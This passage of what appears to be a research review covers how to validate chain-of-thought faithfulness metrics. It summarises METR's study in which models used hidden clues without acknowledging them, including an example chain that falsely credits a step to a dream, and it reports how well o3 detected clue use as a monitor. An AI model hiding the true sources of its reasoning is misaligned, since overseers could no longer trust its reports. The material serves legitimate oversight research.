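The corruption study can instead keep the model fixed and vary how each reasoning chain is corrupted. The researcher deletes a step, replaces it with dots, or replaces it with a fluent but wrong step. If two metrics agree when the text has gaps but not when it is fluent, they probably agree because the gaps disrupt the model. The model's response to garbled irrelevant text gives a separate estimate of disruption for each chain.

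### Forecasting new behaviour

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out predictive validity, which is whether scores forecast later outcomes. If the corruption score measures dependence, it should predict the effect of a new kind of intervention in the reasoning. Suppose the model is solving a problem similar to one already scored, and a user inserts a correction halfway through, such as "the train leaves at ten, not nine". The final answer should reflect the correction more often when the earlier chain had a high score.

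Confidence or difficulty might predict equally well whether the answer follows the correction, so the corruption score has to improve on a forecast based on those two alone. The score should also be better at predicting whether the answer follows the correction than at predicting whether the answer is right. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes this kind of comparison as construct-based differential prediction.

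Even instruments designed for language models can fail to predict their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour and found that the two diverged. It used human ratings as the main criterion because language-model judges might share the models' biases.

### Useful reasoning that is not fully faithful

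Someone monitoring an AI system may care less about whether a chain of thought is faithful than about whether it reveals what the model is doing. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tested the two separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

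Some of the clues were too complex for the models to decode without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the main decoding steps nor mentioned the clue. Under a stricter definition, which requires the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on these clues. One of METR's invented examples shows the difference between the two definitions. In it, the chain falsely says that the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 came from a dream, then openly works through the rest of the calculation.

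OpenAI's o3 then read each problem, chain and answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It also identified about 99 per cent of the runs that used the easiest clues, which the chains often did not acknowledge.

An unfaithful chain can therefore be very useful to a monitor, though these figures may be optimistic. The runs without clues used problems that the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may have relied partly on how hard the problem looked. METR also prompted the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues unusually often. At these rates, if only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five alarms would be false.

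The complex clues made the answers depend strongly on the written steps, because the models needed those steps to reach the answer. That dependence made the reasoning visible but did not ensure an honest account of its source. A high corruption score would likewise be evidence that the answer depended on the steps, but not that the chain disclosed every influence or that a monitor could detect misconduct from it. A researcher who wants to claim that the chain is useful for monitoring should measure detection directly.

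### What to report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The first figure is generous because it includes papers that merely pointed to realistic tasks. Both figures are approximate, since chance-corrected agreement on papers reviewed twice was only 0.52.

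Their eight recommendations are for benchmarks, but most apply to a metric too. For the corruption score, a full report would include:

- the specification and what it leaves out, such as whether the chain acknowledges hints;
- how the researcher chose the questions, and whether the model may have seen them in training;
- the reliability of each measure, the sample size and a confidence interval for every main result;
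- all the correlations, including those that went against the predictions;
- an analysis of chains that the score ranks wrongly, to see whether they share a rival trait.

Training exposure matters because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without relying on its chain. A low corruption score would then be accurate, but it would poorly predict the model's behaviour on new questions. Bean and colleagues also ask authors to explain why they skipped any item, and the same rule would suit empty cells in the matrix.

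### Whether psychometric tools suit models

Psychologists developed these tools to study differences between people. They can test thousands of separate individuals, but there are relatively few models, and many share training data or descend from the same base model. A test must also have measurement invariance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, defines this as measuring the same construct in both samples. A questionnaire that measures anxiety in people may measure something else in a language model.

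*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that two GPT and two Llama models met the Fornell–Larcker criterion for discriminant validity on a questionnaire, as people did. This may not answer the objection, because a model trained on human writing could reproduce the correlations among people's answers without having the attitudes the questions are about.

The objection is strong against giving models human questionnaires but weaker against the corruption study. The study compares chains of thought, and one model can produce thousands of them. Sorting correlations by shared trait and shared method does not assume that models resemble people. Xiao and colleagues argue that evaluating a model is like setting an exam, since both use performance on a sample of tasks to infer an ability that no one can observe. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that psychologists could not run on a person,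 such as blocking its access to one sentence and asking the same question again.

Comparing models requires measurement invariance, meaning that the metric measures the same property in each model, and Garcia's results suggest that ordinary corruption tests lack it. When correct solutions ended with a wrong answer line, accuracy fell from 85 to 39 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, but only from 96 to 94 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same high score could therefore reflect copying of the final answer in one model and reliance on the reasoning in another. The researcher should repeat the validation for each model, and compare scores between models only if the score correlates similarly with the attention-blocking measure and the rival traits in both.
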